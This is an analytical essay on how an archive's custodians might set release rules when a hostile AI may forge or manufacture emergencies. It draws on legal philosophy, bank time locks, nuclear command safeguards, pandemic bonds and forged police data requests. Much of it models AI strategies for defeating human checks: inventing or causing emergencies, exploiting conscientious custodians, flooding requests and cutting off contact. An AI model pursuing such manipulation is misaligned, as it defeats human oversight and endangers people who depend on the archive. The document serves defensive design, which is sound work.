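In *The Gap*, Larry Alexander (1991) describes a gap that can always open between what people have good reason to do and what they have good reason to make their rules require. Suppose an archive's board forbids release unless two ministries confirm the request. It considers an exception for obvious emergencies but leaves it out, because it decides that custodians would apply it wrongly more often than rightly. A custodian then faces an emergency in which release would be best, even counting the harm that a breach would do to the rule. The custodian would be right to break a rule that the board was right to impose. Alexander adds that the board might even be right to punish the custodian for breaking it.

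Rewriting the rule as "Follow this rule unless there are better reasons to break it" does not help, because that is just an instruction to judge each case. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer proposed a compromise, in which people follow a rule unless the reasons against it are especially strong. Let *b* be the strength of the case for release after subtracting every reason to refuse, including the damage to the rule. Judging the case on its merits favours release whenever *b* > 0. Schauer's approach allows release only when *b* > *w*, where *w* is a fixed margin. Cases between 0 and *w* are still in the gap, where the merits favour release but the rule forbids it. The margin would also be a poor defence against a hostile AI, which could invent an emergency serious enough to exceed it.

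In *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, Sherwin (2016) examines the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory, which she considers the most promising way around the problem. Bratman argues that because people have limited time and ability to think things through, it can be rational for them to form stable intentions and act on them without reconsidering. A custodian who refuses a request without considering its merits could therefore be acting rationally. But this defence fails once the custodian does consider the merits and concludes that release would be right, so an AI can defeat it by leading the custodian to that conclusion.

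Sherwin also doubts that it is always rational to avoid thinking about a case. She recalls a story by the nineteenth-century philosopher W. K. Clifford about a shipowner who suppressed his doubts about an old ship and sent it out with passengers. The ship sank. A custodian who looked away from evidence that people were dying would resemble the shipowner. One could reply that such evidence contradicts nothing the custodian believed, since anyone who adopts a strict rule expects it to be wrong sometimes. Sherwin accepts this but thinks the evidence supports the better belief that the rule is worth following except in the present case.

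That conclusion is less convincing when a hostile AI may be behind the evidence. The AI would try to make each request look like an exception, so the evidence may best support the belief that the emergency is fake. Custodians who refuse for that reason are not ignoring the evidence. Sherwin's conflict returns when their evidence is harder to fake, for example if they have walked to the hospital and seen that none of its machines work.

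A conscientious custodian in that position could refuse and live with the consequences, or release and accept the punishment. If there is time, taking the case to the board would be better, because the board can change the rule. Larry Alexander suggests that rule-makers may judge consequences better than rule-followers, because they have more expertise or better conditions for deciding. The board would lose some of that advantage if it had to settle one urgent case overnight while the same AI was writing to its members.

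The gap also gives the AI an obvious strategy, which is to praise the rule, agree that custodians should refuse almost every request, and argue only that the people who wrote it would have wanted an exception in this case. Conscientious custodians are the most vulnerable to this argument because they care about the people they turn away. An AI that knew the rule's wording could also invent an emergency that fell just outside it. Even failed attempts would do harm, because after fifty false claims of an exception, custodians would be slower to believe the next one, which might come from a real hospital.

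Larry Alexander mentions one response, acoustic separation, in which officials announce one rule to the public and quietly apply another. An archive could announce that it never makes exceptions but privately forgive custodians who made a justified one. This would be hard to sustain, because custodians who heard about the leniency would break the rule more readily. People in genuine need might also believe the announcement and not ask.

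### Bank time locks

Nineteenth-century American banks had a similar weakness in their cashiers, until a new kind of lock let them stop relying on the cashier's resolve. By 1867 the combination lock was standard on safes. According to a 1938 newspaper history in Papers Past, New Zealand's digitised newspaper archive, burglars responded by finding out which official set the combination, following him home, breaking in after midnight and threatening to kill him. If they tortured him, he usually gave in.

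The Cabinet's *Souhegan National Bank robbery remembered* (2019) reprints a report of one such raid, in October 1874. Six disguised men entered a cashier's house at about one in the morning, gagged and handcuffed the household, and shut everyone except the cashier in closets. In January 1876, robbers in Northampton, Massachusetts, forced a cashier to give them the combination and took $1.6 million in cash, bonds and other property, according to the New England Historical Society.

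The inventor James Sargent had already built a remedy, the time lock, which keeps a safe shut for a set period, such as Friday evening to Monday morning. He fitted his first one to a bank vault in Morrison, Illinois, in May 1874, according to the safe dealer Safeguard Safes' *The Origins of the S&G Time Lock*. Nobody can open the safe during the set period, according to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*. The cashier still knew the combination, but it wouldn't open the safe in the middle of the night, so there was no point in torturing him for it. The newspaper history in Papers Past credits Sargent's lock with defeating this use of torture.

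An 1876 bank raid in Northfield, Minnesota, shows that a custodian's inability to open a lock protects the contents better than it protects the custodian. According to *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, by the OCC, the American bank regulator, the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, insisted that he could not open the time lock. The safe was actually unlocked, but the robbers believed him and did not try it, which saved the money, though they murdered him. Robbers who find out about a lock only when they arrive may still harm the staff. An archive with such a lock should therefore make the lock's existence widely known, even if it keeps its location secret.

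Time locks also created a new risk because they keep out bankers as well as burglars. If the clock stops, or someone sets it for too many hours, the bankers cannot open their own vault, even if they prove who they are. A bank can usually tolerate this because it knows roughly when it will next need the money and can have someone drill the vault open. An archive's designers would not know when people will need the contents or when the AI will be gone. The AI could wait for an early opening date, but a late one might leave hospitals without the contents for years.

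A time lock does not remove human judgement either, because someone still has to choose the hours. An AI that cannot get a custodian to open the archive at midnight might still persuade the person who sets the lock on Friday afternoon, when nothing seems urgent, to choose different hours.

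## Wrongful release and wrongful refusal

Anyone setting a time lock must weigh the harm of opening too early against that of opening too late. People who write release rules face the same choice with every condition they add. According to the third premise of the dilemma, some genuine needs will not fit rules written in advance, so a strict enough rule will at some point turn away the people it was meant to serve. This has happened to careful rule-writers even when they had no hostile AI to worry about.

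### Rules that failed genuine needs

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after donors had been slow to raise money for an Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A steering body controlled one part of the facility, the "cash window", and could send money to an affected country within days of approving a payment. The other part, the "insurance window", offered up to $425 million, mostly through bonds sold to investors, who would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met conditions fixed in advance. An independent firm checked whether the conditions had been met.

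In August 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak that lasted almost two years. WHO (2020) counted 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths. A news report by Strohecker gives the threshold for a first payment of $45 million as 250 deaths, about a ninth of that toll. The insurance window still paid nothing. A World Bank official explained that the bonds also required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country. According to GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, the outbreak had reportedly not killed enough people outside Congo.

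The Bank had chosen that condition because it wanted the bonds to cover epidemics that crossed borders. But *The devil's in the detail*, a review of pandemic financing, recounts that the facility was also supposed to stop outbreaks from growing into pandemics. A rule that holds back money until people have died in a second country works against that aim. The cash window, where people could use their judgement, paid $50 million towards the same outbreak. The need was genuine by the facility's own purpose, even though the outbreak did not meet the written conditions.

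COVID-19 did meet the conditions, but slowly. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, at least 250 people had to die in countries that borrow from the Bank (a wider group than those eligible for the money), and more than one country had to have 20 or more deaths. Cases also had to be growing exponentially. They first met this growth condition in the week beginning 31 March 2020, but the firm needed the following week's data to confirm it, and its report is dated 16 April. The steering body allocated the money on 27 April, and all of it had reached the recipients by 30 September.

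The World Bank's *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low income countries* (2020) reports that the poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions and 35,195 by 24 April. Waiting for a second week of data made a mistaken payment less likely but delayed the correct one.

It is arguable whether the payment was late. The Bank pointed out that the poorest countries had only 0.62 per cent of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions, and described the money as early support for them. The insurance window also paid the full $195.84 million available for a coronavirus. Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that this was more than the public money put into the facility. Critics cited in *The devil's in the detail* still considered the payment late and too small, and the Bank did not renew the insurance.

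The people who wrote these conditions had historical data on the diseases and worked closely with WHO. Anyone writing an archive's release rule would have no earlier AI catastrophes to learn from.

Rules can also fail by making everyone wait. Compound is a lending service that runs as software on the Ethereum blockchain, and the holders of its tokens vote on changes. In September 2021, an upgrade they had approved had a fault that paid some users far too many tokens. Nobody could switch the payments off. The repair had to go through the same review, vote and waiting period as any other change, which took about a week, and users could keep collecting tokens in the meantime.

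Compound's waiting period was meant to give people time to spot harmful changes. The faulty upgrade passed through it unnoticed, and the waiting period then delayed the correction. An archive could fail in the same way if an impostor patiently met every requirement while a hospital that discovered the deception had to wait its turn to be heard.

These cases support the third premise, but because they are all failures, they are weak evidence of how often a well-written rule fails. An archive's designers would still have to decide how many wrongful refusals to accept in order to prevent one wrongful release.

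### How much evidence a release needs

Suppose that a wrongful release costs *R*, a wrongful refusal costs *F*, and correct decisions cost nothing. Custodians think that a request is genuine with probability *p*. If they release, their expected cost is (1 − *p*)*R*, because they do harm only if the request is forged. If they refuse, it is *pF*. Release is the better choice when *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which rearranges to:

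*p* / (1 − *p*) > *R* / *F*

Custodians should release an archive only if the odds that the request is genuine exceed the harm of wrongful release divided by the harm of wrongful refusal.

Suppose a wrongful release is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and one request in five is genuine. These figures are invented. To justify release, the odds that a request is genuine must exceed 20 to 1, so custodians must be more than 95 per cent sure. Before they see any evidence, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so that ratio must exceed 20 ÷ 0.25, which is 80.

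A ratio of 80 is hard to reach. If 80 per cent of genuine requesters can produce a certain document, fewer than 1 per cent of forgers must be able to produce it. If 10 per cent of forgers can, the ratio is only 8. A convincing plea that hospitals and a hostile AI make equally often has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds that the request is genuine.

The required ratio falls quickly as wrongful refusal becomes more harmful. The table keeps the harm of wrongful release at 20 and assumes that one in five requests is genuine.

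| Cost of wrongful refusal | How sure custodians must be | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 95% | Above 80 |
| 2 | More than 91% | Above 40 |
| 5 | More than 80% | Above 16 |
| 20 | More than 50% | Above 4 |
| 80 | More than 20% | Above 1 |

In the last row, refusal is so harmful that custodians should release on any evidence that favours the requester, however weak, even though four requests in five are forged. Few archives would be in that position, but the harm from refusal changes over time. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week may be losing patients after a month, so a threshold that was right at the start of an emergency can become too strict.

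An AI can therefore get a release either by forging better evidence or by manufacturing urgency, which convinces custodians that refusal would be terrible and so lowers the amount of evidence they ask for. If it persuades them to rate the harm of a refusal at 5 instead of 1, they will accept evidence with a ratio of 20, which should have fallen well short.

The AI can interfere just as easily with the share of requests that are genuine. If it sends so many forgeries that only one request in a hundred is genuine, the ratio needed rises from 80 to 1,980. Real hospitals would then have to meet a standard that perhaps none could meet. An AI whose only goal was to keep the archive shut could achieve it this way without deceiving anyone.

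Some designers will think 20 is far too low a figure for the harm of handing the last clean copy to an enemy. If they put it at 1,000, the ratio needed becomes 4,000 and the archive will hardly ever open. An archive that never opens is no more use to a hospital than one the AI has destroyed, so the loss of the contents cannot count for more than all the good they would otherwise have done. A much higher figure makes sense only if a wrongful release also does harm beyond that loss, for instance by spreading altered software that people trust.

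### Stricter thresholds and better evidence

The same numbers show why strictness alone is a limited remedy. Suppose custodians receive 100 requests, 20 genuine and 80 forged, and can apply the rules below. The lenient, strict and very strict rules use the same evidence and differ only in how much of it they require. The last rule uses better evidence.

| Rule | Genuine requests approved | Forged requests approved | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful releases | Total cost |
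|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Lenient | 90% | 10% | 2 | 8 | 162 |
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 10 | 0.8 | 26 |
| Very strict | 30% | 0.3% | 14 | 0.24 | 18.8 |
| Better evidence | 90% | 0.5% | 2 | 0.4 | 10 |

Moving from the lenient rule to the strict one cuts wrongful releases from 8 to 0.8 but raises wrongful refusals from 2 to 10. The strict rule does worse than refusing everyone, because an approval under it has a likelihood ratio of 50, and more than 80 is needed in this example. The very strict rule, with still fewer wrongful releases and more wrongful refusals, does only slightly better than refusing everyone, so with evidence this weak, a completely rigid archive is close to the best possible.

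With better evidence, the procedure makes half as many wrongful releases as the strict rule and cuts wrongful refusals from 10 to 2. It still accepts some forgeries and refuses some people in need, but the total harm is half that of refusing everyone.

The best threshold also depends on the weight given to each kind of error. If a wrongful refusal has a weight of 5, the strict rule's total is 66 and the very strict rule's is about 75, so the strict rule becomes the better choice. Better evidence reduces the total to 18.

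Real percentages would change over time, unlike those in the table. An AI could study which forgeries got through and send more of that kind, so a check that stopped 99.5 per cent of forgeries in the first month might stop far fewer in the sixth.

### Always and never

The closest established form of this problem is in nuclear command. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes the always/never dilemma, in which weapons should always launch when properly ordered and never without authorisation. Measures that make the weapons easier to use promptly also make an accident or an unauthorised launch more likely. Safeguards slow the response, so an enemy might destroy the weapons or kill the leaders before anyone could give the order.

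The rule that nuclear weapons must never be used without authorization once had little to enforce it. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, describes a visit to a West German airbase in late 1960 by Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew later recalled seeing German aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a young American soldier. He asked what the soldier would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

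Concern about such arrangements led the Kennedy administration to order a technical safeguard, the permissive action link. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook on nuclear weapons, defines the link as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. Sandia Lab News, published by the laboratory that developed the links, describes them as a practical way to improve presidential control over weapons shared with allies.

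A permissive action link prevents the people guarding a bomb from using it until they receive a code. Until then, they are like the unable custodian. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, writes that the links only delay use, because someone with enough time and skill might get round them. Modern versions limit the number of tries.

An archive could use a similar lock, with the code kept far from the contents. But a correct code shows only that somebody who had it decided to send it. In the nuclear case, the president judges whether the weapons are needed, independently of the lock. With a lock on the archive, the AI would direct its efforts at the people who hold the code and the messages between them, instead of at the custodians.

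Leaders also have to plan for their own deaths or a communications failure. If weapons will not work without a central order, they "fail safe", but an enemy can disarm the country by blocking that order. If commanders can use them without such an order, the force can "fail deadly". Narang argues that every nuclear state eventually gives the people who hold its weapons the ability to use them, whatever the formal rules about authority, and that states differ mainly in when they do so.

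Arceneaux compares three times when leaders might delegate control. Delegating in peacetime lets forces respond even after a surprise attack, but creates a constant risk of accidental or unauthorised use. Delegating early in a crisis avoids most of that risk in peacetime, but the handover comes when people are confused and frightened, and the enemy may mistake the preparations for an attack. Leaders who delegate late keep control for longest and do least to escalate the crisis, but they may be unable to answer a first strike.

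An archive's board would face the same choice, since a serious loss of control could cut the board off from its custodians. If only the board can send the code, the archive may stay shut permanently. If each site can open on its own authority after a month without contact, the AI has a reason to block contact for that long. Unlike missile crews, who may have minutes to act, custodians will often have days or weeks to improve their evidence.

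Delegation is also hard to reverse. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) argues that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president's first order. A president who orders a limited strike may soon lose contact, and so has reason to authorise further strikes in advance, or even to send the code that unlocks every missile. Crews could then launch more weapons without asking again. Replacing the codes often takes a full day at a missile base, and much longer for submarines at sea.

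They conclude that no system can have both the flexibility needed in war and complete protection against unauthorised launch. For an archive, the danger would come just after the first proper release. Custodians would have taken keys out of safes and shown outsiders how the procedure works, and the first release would make the next request seem more normal. It would be sensible to change the codes and restore every check before considering another request.

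In practice, institutions that promise both "always" and "never" tend to favour one of them. Burr reports that Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought American nuclear command strongly favoured "always" for much of the Cold War. Minuteman missiles had no locking codes until 1977. If a wrongful release is twenty times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, an archive should favour "never".

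Nuclear engineering also defines "never" as a probability, but an archive can't use the same standard. The Department of Defense requires the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident. Engineers can test a bomb against fire and lightning, but a persuasive AI could learn from failed attempts, so nobody could certify custodians against it with the same confidence.

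### How much discretion to leave

A third option, besides releasing and refusing, is a rule that lets people decide small matters for themselves and forbids large ones. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out when such a rule is best. Its main example is a person deciding how much to save. The person will later learn how badly they need to spend, which is a reason to keep their options open, but they will also be tempted to overspend, which is a reason to give some options up.

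They apply the same mathematics to a constitution that limits government spending. Citizens' welfare is *θU*(*g*) + *W*(*c*), where *g* is public spending, *c* is private consumption, *U* and *W* measure their respective benefits, and *θ* is how much the country needs public spending this year. Only the government learns *θ*. It acts as if the need were *θ*/*β*, where *β* is less than 1, so it always wants to spend more than citizens would. The constitution can only remove some of the government's choices, not reward or fine it.

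Suppose there are two possible levels of need, one twice the other. If the government exaggerates by more than a factor of two, the best constitution fixes a single level of spending, because the government would claim the high need every time unless the higher level was wastefully large. If it exaggerates only slightly, citizens can permit the right amount for each case and it will choose correctly. In between, two levels are still best, but citizens must allow more spending in the high-need case than they would like.

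Amador and colleagues prove that when need can take any value within a range, the best constitution always includes a spending cap. For example, suppose need cannot exceed 100 and the government exaggerates it by a quarter. If the true need is 90, the government will want the spending appropriate to a need of 112.5. That is more than any possible emergency could justify, so citizens lose nothing by refusing the excess.

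The best cap is lower still. It allows the amount that would suit the average need among the cases that reach it, so in the worst emergencies the government gets less than citizens would want it to have. In this model, the best available rule leaves some genuine needs unmet by design, because a cap high enough to meet them all would permit too much waste.

Below the cap, giving the government complete freedom is best as long as higher levels of need do not become rare too abruptly. If they do, forbidding some of the middle options can also help. A more biased government should face a tighter cap.

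All of this depends on the need being private information. If outsiders could observe and verify it, the constitution could state how much to spend in each case, and citizens would not have to choose between control and flexibility. An archive would not face that choice either if its custodians could verify a need for themselves.

By analogy, an archive might let custodians hand out repair manuals as they see fit but forbid them to release its chip designs, however good the argument. That would guard against kind custodians who give hospitals too much. The rule is less obviously suited to a hostile AI, because the government in the model wants too much of something that citizens also value, while the AI's demands may have nothing to do with anyone's needs. The two-level case suggests that a party whose aims differ so much should get no freedom at all. A cap would also have to cover the total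 released over time, or the AI could collect the archive in small pieces.

### When an exception makes things worse

*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) shows that an exception for extreme cases can improve on a rigid rule, but that the same exception can also leave everyone worse off than the rule alone would.

In his model, a government promises a fixed exchange rate. Workers agree their wages in advance, allowing for any devaluation they expect. The government then sees how the economy is doing and can devalue to make labour cheaper and save jobs. It is always somewhat tempted to devalue, because even in ordinary times employment is lower than it would like. A rigid promise removes the temptation but leaves the country with no remedy in a severe slump.

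An escape clause lets a government devalue in a slump. Since nobody can force the government to reserve the clause for severe slumps, Obstfeld assumes that ministers suffer a political penalty whenever they devalue. If the penalty is the right size, they will devalue only when the slump is severe enough.

He measures losses against the best policy that a fully trustworthy government could follow, which has a loss of zero. In one of his examples, the rigid rule produces a loss of 2.162. The best escape clause reduces this to 1.902, with the government devaluing in 13.5 per cent of periods. But the same clause, with the same political penalty, can also produce a loss of 2.653, with the government devaluing in 44.6 per cent of periods.

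The difference lies in what people expect. If workers think that devaluation is likely, they ask for higher wages. Those wages lead to job losses unless the government devalues, so it devalues in smaller slumps than before. The workers turn out to have been right, though nobody has cheated or made a mistake.

When the temptation to devalue is weaker, both possible results of the clause are better than the rigid rule. But making the government less willing to accommodate expectations does not reliably solve the problem. When Obstfeld made the government in the example above somewhat firmer, he found two bad outcomes instead of one, both far worse than a rigid rule. He suggests that it may be best to have no exception if the risk of a bad outcome is substantial.

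Something similar could happen to an archive, although nobody seems to have modelled it. Suppose hospitals hear that custodians make exceptions in emergencies, and some stop paying for their own offline backups. A refusal now does those hospitals more harm. If that harm rises from 1 to 5, the likelihood ratio needed for release falls from 80 to 16. Custodians then open the archive more often, which encourages more hospitals to rely on it. Weaker forgeries also begin to succeed, which would benefit the AI even though it did nothing to cause the change.

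Penalising custodians who use the exception would not reliably solve the problem. The bad outcomes Obstfeld describes occur even when the political penalty is set correctly, and he thinks that in practice nobody knows enough about the economy to set it accurately. An archive's board would know even less about an emergency that had never happened. Before writing an exception, the board could at least ask the hospitals what they would stop doing for themselves once they knew about it.

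## How urgency can be manufactured

A board that writes an exception for emergencies has to decide what counts as one. According to the dilemma's fourth premise, an AI can imitate whatever the board decides on. Such manufactured urgency is a false or deliberately caused emergency meant to bring about a release.

### Fabricated, caused and irrelevant emergencies

The simplest case is a fabricated emergency. A message reports that a hospital's ventilators have failed, when they are working. Anyone who goes to the hospital can see that the report is false, so the AI has to stop the custodians from going, and an invented deadline may be enough to do that.

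In a caused emergency, the AI actually shuts down the ventilators, then lets the hospital ask for help. The doctors are who they claim to be and their patients are dying, so every check on whether the emergency is real will pass, even a visit to the hospital. The AI may not have to write to the custodians itself. It only needs a way to benefit from the release, such as a corrupted hospital computer that will read the archive's contents, or a camera that shows where the courier came from.

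Emergencies that the AI causes are the hardest to deal with because a genuine request can still be dangerous. Release might help the AI as well as the recovery. The patients need help whoever is to blame, so finding out that the AI caused the failure doesn't settle whether to release the contents. Custodians would do better to ask what the AI could gain from this particular release, which depends on where the contents will go and what equipment will read them.

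An irrelevant emergency is a real one that releasing the archive would not relieve. For example, if ventilators have stopped because the generator is out of fuel, clean software will not restart them. The AI only has to attach a request for the archive to a disaster already in the news, and the regional shutdowns that Gruetzemacher describes would provide many.

The running example shows how such a disaster could mislead custodians. The harm from a wrongful refusal, *F*, is the harm that release would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm the disaster is doing. Suppose the disaster's harm is 80, on the scale where the harm from a wrongful release is 20. If release would prevent all of the disaster's harm, *F* is 80, and evidence with a likelihood ratio just above 1 is enough to justify release. If release would prevent only a twentieth of it, *F* is 4, and the ratio must exceed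 20.

### Why a sign of urgency proves little

Suppose that 60 per cent of genuine requesters report deaths, and that at first only 5 per cent of forgers do. A report of deaths then has a likelihood ratio of 12, which makes it useful evidence. Once custodians rely on such reports, the AI will put one in every forgery. The ratio then falls to 60 ÷ 100, or 0.6, and a report counts slightly against the requester. Custodians could put more trust in calm requests until the AI noticed and sent calm ones too.

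Any sign that the AI can produce at will should end up with a ratio of about 1 in this way, so custodians should ignore it when they estimate whether a request is genuine. A sign that is hard or risky for the AI to produce can keep a higher ratio. Blacking out a city takes more effort than writing an email and might help responders find the AI, so the AI would not do it for every forgery. During a regional shutdown, however, it could use a blackout that had already happened.

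Urgency still matters because it lowers the amount of evidence custodians should ask for. They therefore need good evidence about the harm as well as the requester.

### Experiments on haste and urgent wording

Haste also makes the custodians' own checks worse. In an experiment in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, people judged whether messages were legitimate or fraudulent, some of them under time pressure. The researchers scored them on *d*′, which is 0 for someone who cannot tell the two apart and rises with accuracy. The average score was 2.49 without time pressure and 1.70 with it.

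The simplest standard model converts these scores into rough likelihood ratios, if we assume that people lean towards neither trust nor suspicion. Without time pressure, a score of 2.49 means accepting about 89 per cent of legitimate messages and 11 per cent of fraudulent ones, a ratio of about 8. With time pressure, a score of 1.70 means accepting about 80 and 20 per cent, a ratio of about 4. Time pressure therefore roughly halved the likelihood ratio of a typical verdict, but it explained only 4.5 per cent of the variation in scores because people varied so much. Even without time pressure, the ratio is far below the 80 used in the running example.

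The participants also found it harder to spot frauds that threatened a loss than frauds that promised a gain. This is worrying for custodians, because a plea on behalf of dying patients is about avoiding a loss. An earlier experiment, *Email fraud*, also found that people under time pressure judged fewer emails correctly, but the effect was small.

Urgent wording has less consistent effects than an actual time limit. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues showed 180 American workers phishing emails that an AI had written using details of their jobs. Of the 82 comments that mentioned urgency, 43 treated it as a reason to believe the email and 39 as a reason to doubt it. The researchers did not deliberately vary urgency, and the participants knew that every email was fake. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), eight of 25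 people mentioned urgent wording, and six of those eight said it made them less likely to click.

One experiment that varied urgent wording found that it had no significant effect on people's suspicion of phishing emails, although it did affect their suspicion of legitimate ones. The review *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation* describes evidence that urgent cues draw attention away from an email's source, grammar and spelling, but also mentions studies that found no effect. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that payments were concentrated in scams that used time pressure, but its sample was small, and scammers may press hardest when someone already seems ready to pay.

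In workplace tests, the effects of urgency and authority also vary between groups of people and places of work, as Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*. In a 2018 field study that they summarise, both made employees more likely to click, but authority had the larger effect. An AI might therefore gain more by posing as a ministry than by setting a deadline.

Hydari and colleagues also analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. Of the people who clicked in one campaign, 20 per cent clicked in the next, compared with 9 per cent of those who had not clicked. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. Rehearsals could therefore help an archive's board choose custodians as well as train them.

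None of these experiments resembles an archive under sustained attack. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a phishing experiment, gave participants equal numbers of real and fake emails, but notes that most people receive far more real ones. An archive under attack might receive far more fake ones.

### Winning by causing refusals

A hostile AI whose goals don't require a release can keep the archive shut by sending so many forgeries that custodians are right to distrust everyone.

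A flood of forged requests can also ruin a good procedure. The best rule in the earlier comparison approved 90 per cent of genuine requests and 0.5 per cent of forgeries. The table shows the results of using that rule on 20 genuine requests and a growing number of forged ones, with a wrongful release still counted as 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

| Forged requests | Genuine share | Likelihood ratio needed | Cost of using the rule | Cost of refusing everyone |
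|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 in 5 | Above 80 | 10 | 20 |
| 180 | 1 in 10 | Above 180 | 20 | 20 |
| 380 | 1 in 20 | Above 380 | 40 | 20 |
| 1,980 | 1 in 100 | Above 1,980 | 200 | 20 |

With 180 forgeries, the rule does no better than refusing everyone. With 1,980, it does ten times as much harm, although the forgeries are no better made. The custodians would have to refuse all 20 genuine requesters, and they would be right to do so on the evidence they had.

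Delay can have the same result even if the custodians never make a mistake. If three custodians each checked one request an hour for eight hours a day, they would need about 83 days to get through 2,000 requests. A hospital in the middle of the pile would wait about six weeks, and its patients might be dead by then.

False-alarm fatigue is different because it leads people to skip checks that are worth making. If a burglar sets off an alarm every night, the guard may stop getting up by the second week, even though tonight's alarm might be real. Custodians flooded with requests might make the same mistake and skim requests they could have verified. More staff and shorter shifts would help with fatigue, but they would not change the share of requests that are genuine.

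Account lockouts are a closer match. Many login systems block an account after several wrong passwords to stop attackers from guessing. Anyone who knows the username can therefore lock out the owner by entering wrong passwords on purpose. A rule that closed an archive for a month after three forged requests would have the same flaw, though it might seem sensibly cautious to the people who wrote it. The AI could keep the archive closed forever by sending three forgeries a month.

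The calculation assumes that custodians cannot tell where the flood is coming from. If 1,900 of the forgeries arrive through a public address and the hospitals use a separate channel, the flood should not make custodians more suspicious of the hospitals. To cast doubt on the hospitals, the AI would have to get forgeries into their channel too.

### Forged emergency requests from police

Criminals have learned to exploit the exception that technology companies make for emergencies. American police normally need a subpoena or a warrant to get a customer's records. In an emergency data request, an officer instead attests that someone will be hurt or killed unless the company answers quickly. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2024), these requests need no court-approved documents and largely bypass official review, and companies cannot easily tell right away whether a request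 is real.

The exception is used heavily. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that the telephone company Verizon received about 35,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2021 and provided data in roughly 91 per cent of them. Verizon received more than 36,000 in the second half of 2023.

Forgers often work from hacked police or government email accounts, so their requests come from real official addresses. An early report by Krebs on Security found one seller charging $100 to $250 per request. By 2024 another was asking $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request. Neither price would deter a determined attacker, and the difference doesn't show that forgery became harder, because the prices come from different sellers.

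The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warns that criminals use urgency to cut short a company's checks. It reports that in December 2023 forgers were adding statements that someone would suffer greatly or die unless the company replied immediately. It advises companies to look for altered signatures, to check that the laws cited fit the country the request comes from and, if in doubt, to contact the sender and the originating authority.

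Careful forgers prepare for such checks. TechSpot describes a group that gave the names and badge numbers of real officers and faked the police department's phone number. It took its legal citations from public records and checked judges' schedules. Custodians who relied on a list of common mistakes would catch only the forgers who still made them.

Some companies refuse forged requests. PayPal turned down one about a child-trafficking investigation, although it came with a case number and a legal code. Others send requests through Kodex, a company founded by a former FBI agent, which makes officers register and rates them partly on their history of valid requests. Kodex told Krebs on Security that it had processed 1,597 emergency requests in a year and that 485, about 30 per cent, had failed a second round of verification. An archive's designers would want to know how many of those came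 from real officers who could not satisfy the check, as some may have.

Complying this often is not necessarily careless. If about 70 per cent of requests are genuine, the odds that any one request is genuine are about 2.3 to 1. A company that thinks a preventable death is at least as bad as a leaked record needs odds of at most 1 to 1, so it should answer even without further evidence. Archive custodians who think a wrongful release is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal need odds of 20 to 1, so they would need more evidence before releasing anything.

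European figures show how much work more careful checking would involve. Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2025) counted 28,608 emergency requests from EU authorities to eight large companies in 2024, 32 per cent more than in 2023. The SIRIUS Project's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* (2025) puts the growth since 2018 at 977 per cent. The rise fits the worry from Obstfeld's model that people come to rely on an exception once they know it exists, though it is not evidence of fraud.

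The companies listed extra vetting of the requesting authority among the main reasons for delays in answering data requests, so forgers can unintentionally slow down genuine police officers. Europol also describes a shared list of approved police email domains, which helps companies reject requests from invented addresses but not from hacked ones. Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022) quotes US Senator Ron Wyden, who had proposed digital signatures for court orders, as saying that nobody wants companies to refuse legitimate requests when someone's safety is at stake.

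### Help desks and imitated voices

A help desk that resets passwords makes an exception for people who cannot pass the ordinary login check, so its staff have to identify callers in some other way. The American consumer-goods company Clorox alleged in a July 2025 lawsuit that its outside help desk, run by Cognizant, had reset passwords in 2023 for a caller without checking the caller's identity. Clorox put the damage from the attack that followed at about $380 million. Cognizant disputes that it was responsible.

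After a loss of control, many honest requesters would resemble that caller. A hospital whose computers the AI has wiped may have lost the keys and passwords that prove its identity, along with the phone numbers it registered. If the archive accepts only intact credentials, it will refuse the hospitals in the worst trouble. But if it accepts a good explanation for missing credentials, the AI can easily invent one.

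Recognising a familiar voice or face is no longer a safe way to confirm someone's identity. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup confirmed that fraudsters had used fake voices and images to deceive its Hong Kong office. An employee there had sent them about $25 million after a video call with what seemed to be senior colleagues. In July 2025 the US State Department warned diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers. An official described that attempt as unsophisticated and unsuccessful.

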